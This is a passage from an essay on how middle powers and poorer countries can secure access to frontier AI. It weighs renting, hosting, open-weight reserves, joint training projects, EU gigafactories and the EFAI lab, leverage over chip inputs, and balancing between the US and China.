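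| Open-weight models as a reserve | Chips and staff | Weeks | Models some months behind | Everything, but it ages |
| A joint frontier project | Tens of billions | Many years, and it may fail | At best, a model near the frontier | The model, but perhaps no new chips |
| Bargaining with a scarce input | Little money, but a risk of retaliation | Years to build the position | Better terms | A means of hitting back |
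| Siding with one power | Lost trade with the other | Months | Priority, if the power keeps its word | Little |
| Balancing between both | Distrust from both | No fixed end | Some access to each side's technology | Whatever the other side sells |

### Renting, hosting and keeping a reserve

Leicht thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for a whole economy to depend on, because young companies keep changing their prices and products, and foreign customers can rarely enforce the terms. Leicht instead recommends "compute for access" deals, in which a government helps a developer build data centres in return for guaranteed service for itself and standard terms for its companies. The closest example Leicht finds is the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled.

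Using several suppliers from the same country protects a buyer against company failures better than against orders from that country's government. If each of three American suppliers has a 10% chance of failing its customers in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Adding a 5% chance that the US government orders all of them to stop raises the chance of losing all three to about 5.1%, and a fourth American supplier would barely reduce it. Still, a contract with a second supplier would have been useful in June 2026, when Washington's order covered only Anthropic's models.

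The June order applied to foreigners everywhere, so hosting the models in Abu Dhabi would not have preserved access for users there. Local hosting does help in a shortage, if the contract reserves the chips for local users. After a cut-off, local engineers could also load an open-weight model onto the same chips, provided the contract doesn't tie the chips to one developer. For defence and intelligence work, Leicht suggests secure national data centres. If one of these held a copy of the weights and its staff answered to the host government, a foreign order could stop updates but couldn't switch off the model. Few developers of leading models are likely to agree to such an arrangement.

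Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against a cut-off. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) objects that some licences restrict use (Meta's Llama licence rules out most military work) and that security agencies may stop future releases. The first objection doesn't apply to models under the MIT licence, such as DeepSeek's R1. The second is more serious, because if releases stopped, downloaded models that were six months behind the frontier would be 18 months behind a year later.

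A reserve needs a developer to keep it up to date. Leicht suggests that European allies could keep France's Mistral as a joint fallback, as long as governments don't force everyone to use it. Leicht complains, with some exaggeration, that French civil servants can't log in to a home-grown substitute for Zoom and end up making phone calls instead. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion will also be slow to admit that the company isn't catching up.

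### Is using AI well more important than inventing it?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from a major new technology mainly by spreading it throughout their economy, and less by inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it.

In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding credits the wide use of machine tools in American factories and the many ordinary engineers that colleges there trained to use them. A century later Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. In Ding's account it didn't, partly because computers spread faster through American businesses, which had far more software engineers.

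In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) apply similar reasoning to middle powers. They think these countries can compete and even lead at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country with an older model can save more time overall if it uses the model for more of its work. Suppose one country has a model that saves 30% of the time on any task but uses it for only a fifth of its work, saving 6% overall. Another country has an older model that saves 20% per task but uses it for three-fifths of its work, saving 12%. The first country's model would have to save 60% per task to match that.

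That is also how the argument could fail. If the leading powers withhold a model that is better by that much, good adoption elsewhere won't make up the difference. The follower countries in Ding's cases could usually get the technology. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, yet Samuel Slater left in 1789 having memorized the design of a cotton mill, and he helped build one in Rhode Island. Someone who rents a model, however, sees only its answers, and most countries lack the chips and skill to learn much from them by distillation.

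Leicht supports adoption but also thinks that small differences between models may come to matter a great deal. Financial traders already pay heavily to be microseconds faster than their competitors. A country whose attackers have better AI than its defenders is in trouble, even if agencies such as its tax office use last year's model well. Ding's argument is therefore good advice for most of an economy but much less useful to a cyber defence agency. His cases also unfolded over decades, while a country that loses access during a crisis has only weeks to respond.

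### Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, which they call "bridge powers", to train frontier models jointly. They think countries become dependent if they import AI and are left weak if they avoid foreign AI altogether. The group of 29 includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at Oxford.

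The economic argument for countries training a model together is that the cost of training is fixed, however many of them use the model. If twenty countries split a $2.8 billion training run equally, each would pay $140 million and could use the resulting model. The cost of running the model, however, grows with the number of users in each country.

The blueprint's own figures show how far the partners would have to go. In October 2025 the AI clusters it counts in the G7 countries other than the United States had the power of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips. China's had 231,000 and America's 1,079,000. Together, those 79,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 37 days. But the costs of staying at the frontier rise quickly:

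| Year | Projected cost of the leading training run | Projected cost of the leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A cluster of the 2028 kind is within reach of a group of rich countries, if they are willing to buy another soon afterwards.

The blueprint notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is encouraging, but the figure probably overstates how many could be recruited, since it would include a Canadian who has worked in San Francisco for 15 years and may not want to leave. Highly cited researchers also don't always know how to keep a training run going on 100,000 chips. The blueprint recommends attracting researchers with high salaries and a project they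 believe in. It also expects demand for unusually reliable AI from industries such as finance and health care, where European data protection might be an advantage.

Leicht thinks the whole idea is a mistake. The most ambitious projects outside the two leading powers are meant to match the capacity America had a year earlier, and the frontier will have moved by the time they open. Leicht also doesn't expect a new method to let them avoid the expense, because finding one takes many experiments, and the largest companies can run the most. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for much less money. Those examples show that a cheap project can stay some months behind the frontier, but not that one can lead.

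They also cite Airbus as a precedent. European companies founded it in 1970 with government support, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because an airliner design sells for decades, whereas an AI model can be out of date within a year.

A joint project may still be worthwhile as insurance. Countries that can together train a model one year behind the frontier have a fallback that doesn't depend on what Chinese companies choose to release, and they can turn down a bad import deal. The blueprint presents the project as a way to reach the frontier, but it supports that claim less well than its others.

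### What is Europe doing?

The European Union is trying most of these strategies at once. It has reason to hurry because its five largest cloud providers are all American. A Commission report presented in June 2026 warned that relying on foreign providers exposes Europe's data and could interrupt its services (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

The largest part of the plan is computing power. On 30 July the Commission invited companies to bid for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It offered €10 billion and hoped to attract €20 billion from investors. Together this comes to about $4.9 billion per site, less than half of what the blueprint expects the leading cluster to cost in 2027. According to McNeil, electricity in the EU can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. The blueprint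 had expected five sites to be running by 2027, but companies were only starting to bid in mid-2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) adds that only about €1 billion was actually committed and that the chips would still be American. The gigafactories would therefore protect Europe from a shortage of foreign computing power, but not from US export controls.

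Nineteen EU countries also plan to put over €10 billion into the use of AI in industry, according to *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). In November, 59 technology leaders asked for a dedicated AI budget for 2028 to 2034, which suggests they thought the existing plans were inadequate (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*).

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris. They and the European Commission will pool public computing power and private investment to create a research laboratory (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). The laboratory, called the European Future AI Lab, will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent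 le laboratoire EFAI* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The seven governments have not yet settled what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

€1 billion is a lot of money for a research laboratory but very little for a frontier developer. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in under 11 days, by Epoch AI's estimate. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written news summary, says the lab will get 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips are comparable to H100s, a single training run of 10^26 calculations would use about 70% of the year's allowance and leave little for experiments.

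So the lab can't win by scaling up the same kind of model, and it doesn't seem to be trying. Le Fil IA describes its purpose as studying new designs, such as models of the physical world. If one works, Europe would have something to trade, but turning it into a frontier model would probably take one or more of the gigafactories. Leicht's objection about experiments applies here too, although American companies racing each other may neglect unfashionable ideas.

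Canadian researchers and start-ups have gained access to the EU's supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany, and this partnership could grow. However, Loupia (2026) notes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that Europe and Canada together still can't match the giant American data centres.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), an independent plan by a group of experts, prioritizes guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI over building it, because a successful European project would be so expensive. Based on the published budgets, this is the right priority.

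### What can a country offer, or threaten to withhold?

To get a guarantee of access from a leading power, a country needs some way to deter that power from breaking it. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines. South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes many of the chemicals used in chip-making. Leicht urges middle powers to use such positions and to negotiate jointly.

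Bottlenecks like these are powerful but slow to take effect. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries of new machines, existing factories would keep making chips and the shortage would build over a year or more, whereas the US government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. Stopping deliveries would also hurt ASML, which needs American parts and customers. The threat is therefore better for deterring Washington from starting a dispute than for winning one. In Paris in December, ASML and Mistral said they would build European computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. If that goes well, Europe will have a fallback as well as a bottleneck, which would make its threat more believable.

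A large market gives a country a different kind of influence. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of one of its paid ChatGPT plans, because it wanted users in a country of 1.4 billion people. But the offer doesn't bind the US government, which could still order OpenAI to stop.

The United Arab Emirates has bargained harder than most countries. It had money, cheap energy and land for data centres. It also had an alternative in Huawei, but the Emirati AI company G42 dropped Huawei's equipment to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024.

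Abu Dhabi then invested in the American industry through a new company, MGX, which took a stake in OpenAI and joined the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's huge American data-centre project. In March 2025 the White House announced that the Emirates would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would be about a quarter of the Emirates' output each year, so the figure is hard to take literally. The agreement on the Abu Dhabi campus came in May, and G42 got its first big chip licence in November.

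The Emirates went from suspect to partner within about two years of the 2023 chip restrictions. It probably helped that a country of some 11 million people is unlikely to become a rival. This fits Lieshout's version of Grieco's formula, in which a leader can let a much weaker state gain. But the Emirates gave up its Chinese alternative early and got mostly chips and data centres in return. Its investments did not exempt its citizens from the June 2026 order. Few other countries could pay as much for a similar deal.

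### Taking sides or balancing

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies "technological swing states", middle powers with technological ability and enough flexibility to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Its cases, South Korea, Singapore and India, use three strategies. They can delay commitments and hedge until it is clearer which side's technology will win, align with one power on only some issues, or help write rules that both powers accept.

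In Tran's theory, writing rules gives countries without frontier AI influence because even developers can't fully explain how their models work, so regulators have to rely on audits and certificates. Each leading power has reason to distrust the other's certificates, so a third country with trusted institutions could issue certificates instead.

Testing and certifying AI models is a plausible way for a country to gain a say in AI rules, but a weaker way to get access to models. Even if Singapore ran the world's most trusted testing agency, its companies would still need American licences for advanced chips. A leading power would value certificates only if it wanted to reassure its rival, and so far neither leading power has asked a third country to inspect its models.

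Balancing is also harder with some technologies than with others. A bank in Mumbai can rent an American model and keep a Chinese open-weight one in reserve, and Washington will find it hard to object or even to notice. A data centre that mixes Nvidia and Huawei chips is much easier to notice, and G42's experience suggests that an American supplier will make the customer choose between them. Tran concedes that staying non-aligned has become increasingly difficult. Countries that want the best chips will mostly have to side with the United States, but they can still use both American and Chinese models.

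### Countries with little to offer

Poorer countries have the same options in principle, but most lack the money for data centres and the industries that would give them leverage. Researchers at Oxford, led by Zoe Hawkins, counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. People elsewhere use free or cheap chatbots on their phones, if they have a reliable connection, or open-weight models that somebody else hosts. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment says African developers choose models on practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. This favours Chinese models, which are cheap or free.

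Several suppliers offer AI to these countries, mostly on their own terms. American companies offer free versions and training programmes, and China offers courses along with its companies' models. In November 2025 the Emirates, which had just bargained for American chips, promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. Cassava Technologies, an African company, planned to install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. With 3,000 H100s it could run about 85 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each serving many people at once. Training a model that needs 10^26 operations on those chips would take more than two and a half years, so a modest data centre is a sensible way for a poor country to use AI but far too slow for building it.

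Countries without frontier AI have very little bargaining power as customers. If 1% of people in a country of 30 million paid $20 a month, a developer would earn $72 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. A company that left such a market would lose little, and a government that ordered it to leave would face few complaints at home.

Minerals give more leverage to the few countries that have them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in December 2025 it signed a minerals partnership with the United States. It mainly wanted help against rebels in its east. A government can use its leverage only once, and access to frontier models is a lower priority than security, debt relief and electricity.

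Poorer countries could buy AI jointly to get better prices and make cutting them off more embarrassing. The experience with Covid vaccines is discouraging, though. COVAX, an international scheme to buy and share them, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It reached 1 billion only in January 2022, because rich countries had bought up early supplies and India, a major producer, had restricted exports. A joint contract for hosted AI could run into both problems if computing power became scarce. A clinic running a small open-weight model on its own computer could at least keep using it.
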